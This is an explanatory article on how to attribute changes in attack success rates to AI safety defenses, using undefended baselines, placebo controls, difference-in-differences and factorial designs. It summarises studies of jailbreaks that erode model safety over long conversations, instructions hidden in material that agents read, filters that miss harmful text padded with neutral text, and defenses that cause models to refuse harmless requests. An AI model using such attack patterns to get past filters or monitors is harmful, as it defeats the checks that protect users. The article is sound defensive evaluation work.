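# Attributing Safety Effects in AI Evaluations: Undefended Baselines, Factorial Designs and Difference-in-Differences

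## Why a defended system's score cannot show whether the defense failed

Developers usually release large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with defenses, which are measures added to lower a risk. A developer may train the model further to refuse dangerous requests, give it standing instructions, filter out harmful text, or limit the actions it can take. Evaluators test a defended system with attacks, which are requests meant to draw out harmful output, and count how often the attacks succeed. When the count rises from one test to the next, the defense may have failed, as people tend to conclude, or the later attacks may have been harder to resist with or without the defense. If the attacks were harder, the defense could still be as effective as before. Attribution means working out which explanation is correct.

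Long conversations illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. Two studies from 2026, one of filters and one of the models themselves, seem to support this.

### Two studies of long text

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 filters, counting strict and loose settings of the same filter separately, on passages that earlier benchmarks had labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers placed each passage in neutral Wikipedia text and asked the filters to judge the whole. As the total length grew from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of unsafe passages that the filters caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The drop varied widely, with WildGuard going from 86% to less than 1% and OpenAI's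 gpt-oss-safeguard from 84% to 69%. When the researchers filled the length with copies of the unsafe passage instead, detection fell by only 18 points, compared with 51 for the Wikipedia text. Most of the decline therefore seems to occur because harmless text makes the harmful part harder to detect.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three downloadable models, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, with no added filter. Each model received two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who persisted after refusals. At the first reply, between 85% and 100% of answers were safe, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first. Those last figures rest on 2,500 sampled conversations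 for each pairing of model and request, but only two requests were tested. Salmani and Lewis don't attribute the decline to length alone, because the user's pressure and the model's own earlier concessions also accumulate as the conversation continues.

Neither study supports the claim that a filtered chatbot gets more dangerous in long conversations because its filter fails, and a few terms help explain why. An arm is one version of the system under test, run on the same cases as the other versions. For example, one arm might be a chatbot with a filter and the other the same chatbot without it. The second is called the undefended arm because it lacks the defense under test, though its model may well have had safety training. A condition is whatever changes between tests, such as the attack, the language or, here, the length of the conversation. Testing two arms under two conditions gives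 four cells, each with its own measured rate. The usual rate is the attack success rate (ASR), where lower is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge rules successful in eliciting undesirable behavior.

Salmani and Lewis roughly filled two of the four cells, since their rate of unsafe replies can stand in for an ASR without a filter, early and late in a conversation. They found a baseline shift, a change in the undefended ASR from one condition to another. They had no defended arm, so their data can't show whether a filter would have stopped the extra harm. Chen and colleagues filled none of the cells, because their filters had no chatbot behind them and no attack could succeed or fail. A passage that slips past a filter leads to harm only when the model then complies, and a model might refuse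 much of what the filter misses. We also can't simply multiply one study's numbers by the other's. That would assume that the attacks a filter misses are exactly as likely to work on the model as the attacks it catches, and the two studies used different texts.

There is an awkward link between the studies, too. Salmani and Lewis scored their replies with Llama Guard 4, which is one of the filters that Chen and colleagues tested. Its catch rate on unsafe passages fell from 55.5% to 7.3% as the surrounding text grew. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for what a faulty judge does to a score:

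expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose half of all attacks truly succeed. A judge with Llama Guard 4's error rates would then report an ASR of about 31% on the shortest texts and about 4% on the longest. An error like that would hide a decline in safety, so the decline that Salmani and Lewis saw may if anything be too small. It is hard to say how far the error carries over to hostile conversations, because they are not much like a single harmful passage surrounded by encyclopedia text.

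### One defended score, three endings

Now suppose an evaluator has all four cells. In this invented example, a chatbot with a filter has an ASR of 10% in short conversations and 30% in long ones. Without the filter, its ASR in short conversations is 40%. The table gives three possible values for the fourth cell, the undefended ASR in long conversations.

| Undefended ASR in long conversations | Undefended ASR, short → long | Defended ASR, short → long | Defense effect, short → long | DiD |
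|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 60% | 40% → 60% | 10% → 30% | −30 → −30 | 0 |
| Stays at 40% | 40% → 40% | 10% → 30% | −30 → −10 | +20 |
| Falls to 30% | 40% → 30% | 10% → 30% | −30 → 0 | +30 |

The defense effect is the defended ASR minus the undefended ASR in one condition, so a negative number means the defense lowers the risk. The last column shows the difference-in-differences (DiD), which is the defense effect in the new condition minus the effect in the old one. A positive DiD means the defense weakened by that many percentage points.

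If the undefended ASR rises to 60%, the filter still removes 30 points, as before, and the whole rise comes from attacks working better on the model itself. As a share of successful attacks stopped, however, the filter has gone from three quarters to half. If the undefended ASR stays at 40%, the filter has lost 20 of its 30 points, which accounts for the whole rise. If the undefended ASR falls to 30%, the filter no longer lowers the ASR in long conversations, but the model alone has become safer there, which hides part of the filter's lost effectiveness.

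The arithmetic behind the table is short:

rise in defended ASR = baseline shift + DiD

The defended score of 20 is 20 + 0 in the first row, 0 + 20 in the second, and −10 + 30 in the third. An evaluator who sees only the defended score cannot tell which of these sums produced it. Running ten thousand more attacks on the defended system would estimate the score more precisely but would not separate its two parts.

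The undefended arm provides a counterfactual by showing what the same system does on the same cases without the defense. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with clinical trials, which compare patients on a new treatment with patients on the standard one. If a trial followed only the treated patients and found that more of them died in winter, its doctors couldn't tell whether the drug works less well in winter or whether more patients die in winter with or without it. Unlike a doctor, an AI evaluator can put the same case through both arms.

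Evidence is mixed on how undefended risk changes with conversation length. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models on users who say they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. The measured baseline shift would therefore be about +37 points between the first two turns and about −10 between the last two. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) found hardly any build-up of risk over conversations of up to ten rounds. All four successful attacks came in the first two rounds, and the models that held out mostly settled into refusing. This result is only suggestive because the study covered just 15 conversations.

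Undefended risk can also fall for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models multi-step tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of filler (a token is a word or a piece of one). As the filler grew, GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful tasks more often, while Grok 4 Fast refused them less often. But at 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. A model that cannot carry out harmful requests will have a low ASR even if it rarely refuses them.

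*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results much like the row in which the undefended ASR falls while the defended ASR rises. The condition that changes is the kind of jailbreak, an attack that tries to talk a model out of its safety training. On one target model, switching from an attack called Adaptive to one called SeqBreak lowers the undefended ASR from 83.3% to 51.7%. When a filter labelled XG checks the model's output, the same switch raises the ASR from 35.7% to 51.2%. The filter therefore lowers the ASR by about 48 points against Adaptive but only half a point against SeqBreak. Anyone who saw only the defended scores would conclude that SeqBreak is the stronger attack, even though it is weaker against the undefended model.

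With a second filter in the same experiment, labelled LG, the ASR rises from 1.5% to 35.3%, but the filter still lowers SeqBreak's ASR by about 16 points. The paper's other measure counts an attack as successful if it works within the permitted number of queries. By that measure, the undefended ASR is 100% for both attacks, and the ASR with LG rises from 6% to 97%. Because the baseline doesn't change, the DiD equals the whole rise, although the baseline could not have gone above 100%.

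### Four claims and the cells they need

People who report a rise in defended ASR often slide between four claims, and each needs different evidence.

Claiming that a defended system is safe requires only its ASR in the condition that matters and a decision about how much risk is tolerable. In the invented example, that ASR is 30% regardless of the undefended result, and someone deciding whether to release the chatbot for long conversations may not need any other measurement. But the claim does not attribute the system's safety to the defense. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested five defenses against single-message attacks on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 and found an ASR of 0% with each. The ASR was also 0% with no defense, so the model did not need one to reach that score.

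To show that a defense helps in a given condition, an evaluation needs two cells from that condition, one defended and one undefended. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports both. Its defense plants fatal flaws in the harmful instructions that a model gives once an attacker has removed its safety training, so a higher flaw rate is better. One model, gpt-oss-20b, already had a flaw rate of 0.452 under attack with no defense, so for that model the gain over this floor is more informative than the defended rate. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the same kind of claim, reporting that an update improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no absolute levels, so the remaining risk is unknown, but the figures support the claim that the update helps in the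 long conversations OpenAI tested.

The post's figures don't show whether the defense helps less in long conversations than in short ones. That comparison needs all four cells, and the post has no figures for short conversations. To test OpenAI's earlier statement that safety training may degrade as a conversation grows, an evaluator would likewise need to run the model with and without that training, in both short and long conversations.

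"The defense caused the rise" is the least precise of the four claims because it can mean two things. Usually people mean that the defense became less effective. Testing that takes the same four cells, and in the invented example, the share of the rise it explains ranges from none (undefended ASR at 60%) to more than all (undefended ASR at 30%). The DiD can show that the benefit shrank, but not why. The claim can also mean that the defense itself does harm, which takes only two cells to test. Pratap and colleagues found this with SmoothLLM, a defense that scrambles some characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the answers. It raised the ASR on Microsoft's Phi-4 model from 24% to 38%. The filter in the invented example doesn't raise the ASR in any of the three endings.

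The same study shows how easily a missing cell goes unnoticed. Its main results table lists a mean ASR of 13.33% for undefended models facing single messages and 42.10% for models with a conversation monitor facing attacks spread over four turns. The row below lists the change relative to no defense as +28.8. Pratap and colleagues warn in the caption that the monitor's figures are not comparable with the others, and they are right, because both the defense and the type of attack have changed. Chouldechova and colleagues give a medical equivalent, in which two-year survival on a new drug is compared with three-year survival on the old one.

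The monitor's alarm counts allow a rough guess at the missing undefended cell. Of 6,000 monitored conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful attack, and the monitor raised an alarm in 523 of the others. If the monitor can change an outcome only by raising an alarm, then without it between 2,526 and 3,049 attacks would have succeeded, for an undefended ASR of 42% to 51%. Under that assumption, the monitor lowered the ASR by at most 9 points, and the models would have done no better against these attacks without it. Whether the monitor works less well on spread-out attacks than on single messages is unknown, because nobody ran it on single messages.

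## Choosing and checking the undefended comparison

Researchers can fill a missing undefended cell by switching the defense off and rerunning the same attacks, but few defenses change only one thing. A safety prompt also makes the input longer, safety training also alters the model in unintended ways, and almost any filter rejects some harmless requests. Any of these could change the ASR by itself. Depending on the claim, the right comparison may therefore be the bare system or a matched control, which is an arm that receives a similar change with no defensive purpose.

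### The same system without the defense

To create the simplest undefended arm, the evaluator deletes the safety prompt, disconnects the filter or goes back to the model as it was before the extra training, and changes nothing else. The difference between the arms is then the total effect of adding the defense, including side effects, which is usually what someone deciding whether to install it wants to know.

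Keeping everything but the defense the same is harder than it sounds. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) reanalyzed published tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The attacks were malicious instructions hidden in material the agents read. One defense seemed to raise the rate of harm to 41.7%, but the defended runs covered one family of attacks while the undefended runs covered fifteen. When the researchers compared runs from the same family, every defense lowered the rate of harm, and on GPT-4o the strongest cut it from 47.7% to 6.8%.

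The two arms should also run at the same time. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a defense that adjusts a model's internal activity while it reads text from outside sources, to make it less likely to obey instructions in that text. Two undefended runs of the same 180 cases gave success rates of 48.9% and 45.7% on Qwen3-30B, and two on GLM-4.5-Air gave 22.2% and 18.3%. Because an old baseline can be off by several points even when the model hasn't changed, Russinovich ran every defense alongside its own undefended arm.

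Evaluators also need to choose the comparison before they see the results. Bhatti and Vaddina tested safety routers, which send each request to whichever of several models seems least likely to answer it harmfully. Routers are usually compared with the best single model, and the result depends heavily on how that model is chosen. With 44 models available and categories of request absent from the router's training data, the router's harm rate was 8.2%. The models that did best on each batch of test requests had a rate of 0%, but nobody could have identified them in advance. The models that had done best on the training requests had a rate of 11.3%, so by that fairer comparison the router reduced the harm rate by about 3 percentage points. Choosing in hindsight can also make a defense look better than it is, for example if a developer tries several undefended versions and reports the one that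 did worst.

### Placebo edits: neutral text and rewording

Drug trials use placebos because taking any pill can change how patients feel. Models also react to changes that should not matter, and a placebo edit measures that reaction.

For a safety prompt, the obvious placebo is a neutral passage of the same length in the same position. The difference between the bare system and the neutral-text arm is the effect of adding any text, and the rest of the defense effect comes from the safety wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version of this placebo in tests of medical advice, adding "A family member came with me to the appointment" to each case.

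Their results also show why a placebo should match the safety prompt in length. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B whether a patient could manage at home. The model changed its answer 6% of the time when they reworded 5% of the tokens in a case, and 14% of the time when they reworded 60%. A one-line placebo would therefore be a poor match for a two-page safety prompt. Trying several neutral passages is also worthwhile, because neutral text can have its own effects, as when Wikipedia passages hid harmful text from filters in Chen and colleagues' study.

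The same idea applies to defenses that add no text. CounterSteer pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, so Russinovich also tried pushes of the same size in random directions. On one set of 141 cases, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time with a random push and 2.6% with the chosen one. This suggests that the direction matters, but the difference was not statistically significant with only six random directions to compare against. Two of the random pushes hurt the agent's ordinary work more than the real defense did, so much of the defense's harm to that work probably comes from pushing the model in any direction at all.

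When a study tests a change of wording, a paraphrase that preserves the meaning is a closer placebo. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, the answer changed 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first does not by itself show gender bias.

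Any edit to a text makes incidental changes along with the intended one. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency-room triage, changes the patient's gender and first name together in its main test, and changes the gender but keeps the name in another version. Its researchers also ran 500 cases twice through Google's Gemini 3 Flash with identical inputs, to see how often answers change with no edit.

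Repeating identical inputs is worthwhile but not enough. Yang and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical triage. Of 24 effects, 14 exceeded the model's run-to-run variation, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase that changed as many tokens. In their main set of 120 tests against paraphrases, only 5 were statistically significant, all for more expressive language on the smaller of two models.

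To check whether such a strict control could hide real effects, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male. The smaller model's answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase, so the method does detect strong effects. It could miss weaker ones because the triage tests used only 100 cases and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning can inflate the baseline rate of changed answers. A null result here means only that the effect looked no different from that of a paraphrase, which doesn't show that there was no effect.

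Counting changed answers also hides the direction of the changes. If an edit changes 14% of outcomes, the ASR rises by 14 points when every change is from refusal to compliance, but stays the same when half the changes go each way. Yang and colleagues found a mild case of this when they asked a model to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 points more answers than paraphrasing did, but making a biography female consistently moved the model's leaning toward "nurse". Evaluators of a defense should therefore compare the placebo and the real change by their effect on the ASR, not just by how many outcomes they change.

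*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used placebos of two strengths to test guards, which are models that judge whether an agent's next action is safe. In 1,220 test steps, the researchers translated only the user's request, left the action unchanged and counted how often the verdict changed. One control altered only the request's spacing, and six others reworded it in English. For the four guards built specifically to judge agents, translation changed verdicts 2.9 to 7.7 percentage points more often than the spacing control did. English rewording changed them 1.3 to 3.5 points more often than the spacing control, a little under half the translation effect for each guard. Language therefore had an effect, but a study with only the spacing control would have attributed to it some changes that any rewording can cause.

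An evaluator who suspects that a filter works less well in Swahili can use the same method, running reworded English attacks through both arms along with the original English attacks and their Swahili translations. If the defense effect shrinks as much after rewording as after translation, the weakness isn't specific to Swahili.

### Harmless training with the same budget

Defenses that retrain the model need another kind of placebo, because any further training can change a model's behavior. *Fool's Gold* cites evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety.

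Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, built this control for four cases in which a defense against one risk had apparently increased another. They trained the original model on school math problems instead, matching the learning rate, number of training steps, batch size and, broadly, which parts of the model the training could update. The table gives the change in the second risk as a percentage of the original model's score.

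| Defense and model | Risk that rose | After defense training | After harmless training | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO (for privacy), Llama-3.2-1B | Complying with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% | 41.0 |
| Unbias (for fairness), Llama-3.2-1B | Misjudging privacy norms | +35.7% | +10.1% | 25.6 |
| Unbias (for fairness), Llama-3.1-8B | Misjudging privacy norms | +19.6% | −12.5% | 32.1 |
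| Task Vector (for fairness), Gemma-2-2B | Complying with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% | 36.4 |

Harmless training did not fully reproduce the rise in any of the four cases, which is decent evidence that something about the defenses caused it. The results also show that comparing a defended model with the untouched model can mislead in either direction. Harmless training lowered the risk for NPO, so this comparison understates the defense's effect. For Task Vector, about a third of the rise also appeared with harmless training, so the comparison overstates the effect.

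These results call for some caution. Meng and colleagues chose the four cases from the study's 166 comparisons because the risk had risen in them, so the controls can't show how often ordinary training explains such side effects. They also used a single harmless dataset, and training on something other than math might change the risks differently. Relative changes look large when the starting risk is tiny, so a rise from 1% to 3% is a 200% increase. The researchers excluded from their totals any comparison with a starting score of at most 0.05 and an absolute change of less than 0.05, which removed 11 of the 108 comparisons in their main experiment.

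A training control can also isolate one part of a defense. The defense in *Fool's Gold* trains a model while simulating the attack that will later remove its refusals. To test whether the simulation matters, the paper compares versions of Qwen3-14B trained to print a harmless marker with and without the simulated attack, under the same constraints on normal behavior. The versions trained with the simulation printed the marker in 0.55% of answers before a real attack and 99.98% after it. The versions trained without it printed the marker in 78.31% of answers before the attack and 0.14% after. Because the training otherwise matched, the simulation must account for the difference.

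### An undefended model that is just as cautious

A defense can lower the ASR by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, harmless ones included. On gpt-oss-20b, one of the rival defenses in *CounterSteer* let no attacks through, but the agent completed only about 11% of the ordinary tasks it could do without the defense. Comparing that agent with the same agent without the defense would credit the defense with the whole drop in ASR. A fairer comparison is with an undefended model that refuses just as often.

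Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, studied this question in small guard models that allow or block an agent's proposed actions. Such a guard estimates the probability that an action breaks the rules and normally blocks the action if that probability is above 50%. They first measured how many permitted actions the defended guard blocked. They then lowered the undefended guard's threshold until it blocked as many permitted actions, attacked both guards, and compared how many prohibited actions each let through.

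Across 72 combinations of defense, guard and policy, the defenses won 45, tied 21 and lost 6. One guard accounts for 19 of the ties, largely because three of the four defenses change only the names of the answer options, and that guard never receives those names as input. Without that guard, the defenses won 40, tied 2 and lost 6, so they usually did more than make the guards stricter. They may still not be worth using, because the defense that never lost blocked 68.7% of permitted actions under one policy, and attackers who knew how the defenses worked could still get past them.

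Equal caution isn't always available. In one case, lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% raised the share of permitted actions blocked from 26.0% to 70.7%, with no setting in between. A chatbot may have no threshold at all. An evaluator can then calculate what random refusal would achieve. If the undefended ASR is u and the defense causes the system to refuse an extra share b of harmless requests, refusing that share of all requests at random would leave an ASR of

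u × (1 − b)

If the undefended ASR is 40% and the extra refusal rate is 10%, random refusal would lower the ASR to 36%. A useful defense should easily do better than that, so this is a much weaker test than a matched threshold.

### An undefended model after the same attack

Some defenses, such as the planted flaws in *Fool's Gold*, matter only after an attacker has changed the model. The original model would be a poor baseline because it refuses, so it gives no instructions to check for flaws. The study therefore has four arms: the original model, the original model after the attack, the defended model, and the defended model after the attack.

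The defense's gain is the flaw rate under attack with the defense minus the rate under attack without it. The undefended rate ranged from 1.8% of answers for gemma-4-31B to 45.2% for gpt-oss-20b, and subtracting it changes how the models rank. With the defense, gpt-oss-20b looks better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, with a flaw rate of 72.6% compared with 65.4%. But the defense added 27 points on gpt-oss-20b and 59 on Qwen. On 100 fresh prompts, the gain on gpt-oss-20b was 13.5 points.

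The attacked but undefended arm also guards against a different mistake. Attacks can damage a model's knowledge, and a damaged model gives flawed instructions with or without a defense. The study tested this with a second attack, which retrains the model by rewarding it for complying. Afterward, the defended Qwen3-14B made fatal errors in 53% to 65% of answers, while undefended models that had gone through the same attack did so in under 9%. Damage from the attack therefore explains little of the defended rate. (If the worry is a backdoor planted in the training data, the matching arm is a twin that was never poisoned.)

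### Is the undefended arm really undefended?

An arm without the defense under test can still contain other protection. In one group of agent systems that Bhatti and Vaddina studied, the two safest were the same model with and without a defensive prompt, and that model had already been trained against hidden instructions. The version without the prompt is a fair baseline for measuring the prompt's effect, but its harm rate is not that of an unprotected model.

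The test scenario can also contain hidden protection, such as a warning about untrusted content or a label on the place where the attack appears. Russinovich found that 483 of 1,271 tool descriptions in the *CounterSteer* material contained a note marking the field that would carry the attack. The results hardly changed when Russinovich removed the notes and reran the cases. The check was still worth running, because effective notes would have lowered the undefended ASR and made the defense look less useful than it was.

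A technical setting can block attacks even when no defense is in place. Russinovich's first agent tests stopped each of the model's turns after 768 tokens, which cut some attacks off before they could finish. Raising the limit to 4,096 increased gpt-oss-20b's undefended ASR from 36.1% to 46.5% on the same 172 cases. Among the runs that the old limit had cut short, it rose from 15.6% to 51.1%. The defended ASR rose only from 6.8% to 7.9%, so the apparent benefit of the defense grew from about 29 points to about 40. If an evaluator had used the short limit in one condition and the long limit in another, the DiD would have been about 10 points because of the token limit alone.

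Evaluators can catch problems like these by first requiring the attack to succeed on the undefended model. Before training any defense, *Fool's Gold* checked that each undefended model gave accurate harmful content once attacked. It accepted an attack on any version of a model only if the attacked model refused at most 20% of a reserved set of requests, produced broken output at most 25% of the time, and gave answers that a judge accepted as real compliance. If an attack fell short, the study searched for a stronger one instead of crediting the defense.

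Filters run by the vendor, the company supplying the model, are harder to deal with because an evaluator who uses the vendor's service may be unable to switch them off or even see them. Suppose the bare model has an ASR of 40%, and the vendor's hidden filter lowers it to 10%. If the evaluator's own filter catches exactly the same attacks, removing it leaves the ASR at 10%. The evaluator would then measure a defense effect of zero, even though the same filter would lower the bare model's ASR by 30 points. Zero is the correct measure of what the filter adds to that service, but it would be a mistake to assume the same effect where the model runs without the vendor's filter.

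Hidden filters also make changes over time harder to interpret. If the vendor's filter stops working against a new kind of attack, the ASR rises in the arm that the evaluator calls undefended. The evaluator correctly concludes that their own filter didn't cause the rise, but records the vendor filter's failure as a baseline shift.

When a model's weights are public, the evaluator can run a copy without the vendor's service. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this with Google's Gemma 4 26B, and their copy agreed with the hosted version on 98% of verdicts, so a hidden filter is unlikely to have had much effect on those results. Evaluators can't run this check on a closed model, but they can ask the vendor for unfiltered access or claim only what the defense adds to the service as sold. In either case, both arms should run over the same period, because the vendor may change the model or its filters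 without notice.

### When a defended zero means nothing

A defended ASR of 0% is not evidence that a defense works if the attacks also fail without it, as was the case with the five defenses tested on Qwen 3.6.

Bhatti and Vaddina examined four policies meant to limit an agent's actions, such as asking the user for confirmation or denying network access. No attack succeeded under any of them in 130 episodes. If all 130 counted, the 95% confidence interval for the true ASR would reach only 2.8%. But after the researchers matched defended and undefended episodes by model, type of attack, repeat number and sandbox setting, only 10 were informative. With no successes in 10 episodes, the interval reaches 30.8%.

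A large number of episodes can similarly make a defense look better tested than it is. Russinovich replayed 2,052 episodes with attack texts that had succeeded in a public contest. Against gpt-oss-20b, 128 of the attacks worked without CounterSteer and none worked with it. Those 128 are good evidence for the defense, but the other 1,924 would probably have failed anyway. Elsewhere, the study judges the defense mainly on material where attacks do work. Against an undefended Gemma-4-31B, attacks succeeded 87% to 100% of the time in web pages, 5% to 11% in structured data records and never in ordinary prose, so only the web pages could provide much evidence about the defense.

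An undefended ASR of zero can also distort the DiD. Suppose a filter has a defended ASR of 0% against both old and new attacks. The undefended ASR is 40% for the old attacks and 0% for the new ones, perhaps because the new ones are badly made. The defense effect goes from −40 to 0 points, so the DiD is +40. Taken literally, this means the defense has weakened by 40 points, even though no attack got through it. The evaluator needs new attacks that work on the undefended system before they can learn anything about the filter from the DiD.

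Finding no change can be equally uninformative. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, the guard Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict when they translated the user's request. Its verdicts also stayed the same in all 3,660 pairs when they withheld the request altogether. The verdicts in this test did not depend on the request, so translating it could not have changed them, and the result does not show that the guard handles every language equally well.

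### Which comparison fits which claim

| Claim | Comparison arm | Explanation that the arm helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the defense makes this system safer | The same system without it, on the same cases in the same run | The cases or the model's behavior differed between runs |
| The wording of a safety prompt makes the difference | Neutral text of equal length in the same position | Any added text would have had this effect |
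| The defense is weaker in another language | Both arms again, on reworded cases in the original language | Any rewording would have weakened it |
| Safety training caused a benefit or a side effect | Harmless fine-tuning with the same update budget | Any further training would have done so |
| The defense tells attacks from harmless requests | An undefended model with its threshold moved to block as many harmless requests | The system merely refuses more |
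| The defense still works after an attacker alters the model | An undefended model after the same attack | The attack itself produced the result |
| The defense adds protection to a vendor's service | The same service without the defense, over the same period | The vendor's own filters did the work |
| The defense stops every attack | An undefended arm in which those attacks often succeed | The attacks would have failed anyway |

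## Crossing defenses with attacks and with each other

Comparing a defense with a sound undefended arm shows the defense's effect in one condition. To find out whether it works as well against another attack, or alongside another defense, an evaluator has to test the combinations. A factor is anything the experiment varies, such as the attack, and its levels are the versions tested, such as an old attack and a new one. A factorial design tests every combination of levels. The smallest has two factors with two levels each, which gives the four cells needed to calculate a DiD.

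### What a combination can reveal

The factors can also be two defenses. In this invented example, a chatbot has an ASR of 60% with no defense, 30% with defense A, 40% with defense B and 25% with both.

| | Without B | With B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| With A | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Effect of A | −30 | −15 | |

A's effect is −30 points without B and −15 points with it. The main effect of A is the average of the two, −22.5 points. The interaction is the second minus the first, +15 points, which means that A removes 15 fewer points when B is present. This is the same calculation as the DiD, with B in place of the new attack. B's effects give the same interaction, because B's effect is −20 points without A and −5 points with it.

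When the interaction is large, a defense's main effect may not match its effect in any real system. In this example, nobody who installs A would see the ASR fall by 22.5 points.

Many evaluators change one factor at a time, testing the system with no defense, then with only A, then with only B. These tests give ASRs of 60%, 30% and 40%, but repeating them won't determine the ASR with both defenses. If the reductions add up, it will be 10%. If each defense stops its usual share of attacks (half for A, a third for B), it will be 20%. If A already stops everything that B would stop, it will be 30%, and if the defenses interfere with each other, it could be higher.

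The example also shows why an interaction should be reported with its scale. The actual ASR of 25% is 15 points higher than expected from adding the reductions, but only 5 points higher than expected from multiplying the shares.

A factorial design also makes better use of each run. If 400 runs are split evenly over four cells, all 400 help estimate the main effect of A, because 200 have A and 200 don't. If they are split over three cells, only about 267 help estimate it. Estimating the interaction usually takes a larger sample than estimating the main effects.

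### Sharing the credit between two defenses

Together, A and B lower the ASR by 35 points. There are at least three reasonable ways to divide this reduction between them.

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each defense to the bare system | 30 | 20 | 50 | Which defense is better if we can have only one? |
| Remove each defense from the stack | 15 | 5 | 20 | What would we lose by dropping this one? |
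| Average over both orders of installation | 22.5 | 12.5 | 35 | How can we divide the total so that it adds up? |

The sums differ because either defense alone would stop some of the attacks. If neither defense ever helps an attack succeed, these attacks account for 15 points of ASR. They are counted twice when we sum the effects of adding each defense alone, and left out when we sum the effects of removing each from the stack, because the other defense still stops them.

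Credit can also be averaged over the orders in which the developer could install the defenses. If A comes first, it gets credit for 30 points and B gets the remaining 5. If B comes first, it gets 20 and A gets 15. The averages are 22.5 for A and 12.5 for B. Game theorists call this division the Shapley value, and its shares always add up to the true total. With two defenses, the shares equal the size of the main effects, but with three or more they can differ.

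The averaged credit of 12.5 points is useful in a summary but a poor guide to decisions. A developer who drops B to save money will lose 5 points of protection, while a developer with no defenses who can afford only B will gain 20 by adding it.

### Do stacked defenses fail on the same attacks?

How much two defenses overlap depends on whether the same attacks get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship for two defenses that check the same input. If a share p₁ of attacks gets past one and a share p₂ gets past the other, the share that gets past both is

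p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. In the invented example, A lets through half of the attacks that work on the bare system, and B lets through two thirds. If their failures were unrelated, a third of those attacks would get past both, for an ASR of 20%. The actual 25% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. B still helps, but by less than it would if it failed on different attacks.

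Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that attacking each defense separately and checking whether the same harmful requests succeed does not measure ρ, because an attacker writes a different prompt for each defense. Some requests are also easier to get answered whatever the defense. When the researchers attacked the undefended model twice, independently, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. They then tested seven defenses, and none of the 21 pairs exceeded that level by a measurable amount. Without the undefended comparison, they might have attributed the correlation between defenses to shared weaknesses.

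Multiplying separate results can make a stack of defenses look better than it is. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, the assembled stack let through more attacks than the separate measurements predicted. It also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

Sometimes one defense breaks another. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defenses for the memory of AI agents, first one at a time and then together. In the first version of the stack, the way the defenses were wrapped around one another cut one of them off from the memory store, and it failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the problem before the reported runs. They warn that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

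### Leaving out some of the combinations

Each extra defense doubles the number of cells, so seven defenses make 128 combinations and ten make 1,024. A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing a carefully chosen subset of the combinations, but it cannot separate certain effects from each other.

Suppose we add a third defense, C, which does nothing at all. A full design would have eight cells. Half of it could consist of these four:

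| Defenses present | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A and B | 25% |
| A and C | 30% |
| B and C | 40% |

The ASR averages 35% in the two cells with C and 42.5% in the two without it. This 7.5-point difference comes from the overlap between A and B, but it looks like an effect of C because this half of the design confounds the main effect of C with the interaction of A and B. The main effects it gives for A and B are right only because C doesn't interact with either. Running the other four cells would show that the difference doesn't come from C.

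Plackett-Burman designs can screen up to 11 factors in 12 cells, but they mix each main effect with many interactions. Designs like these suit a first search for defenses worth testing properly. They are risky for dividing credit among stacked defenses, whose effects are likely to overlap.

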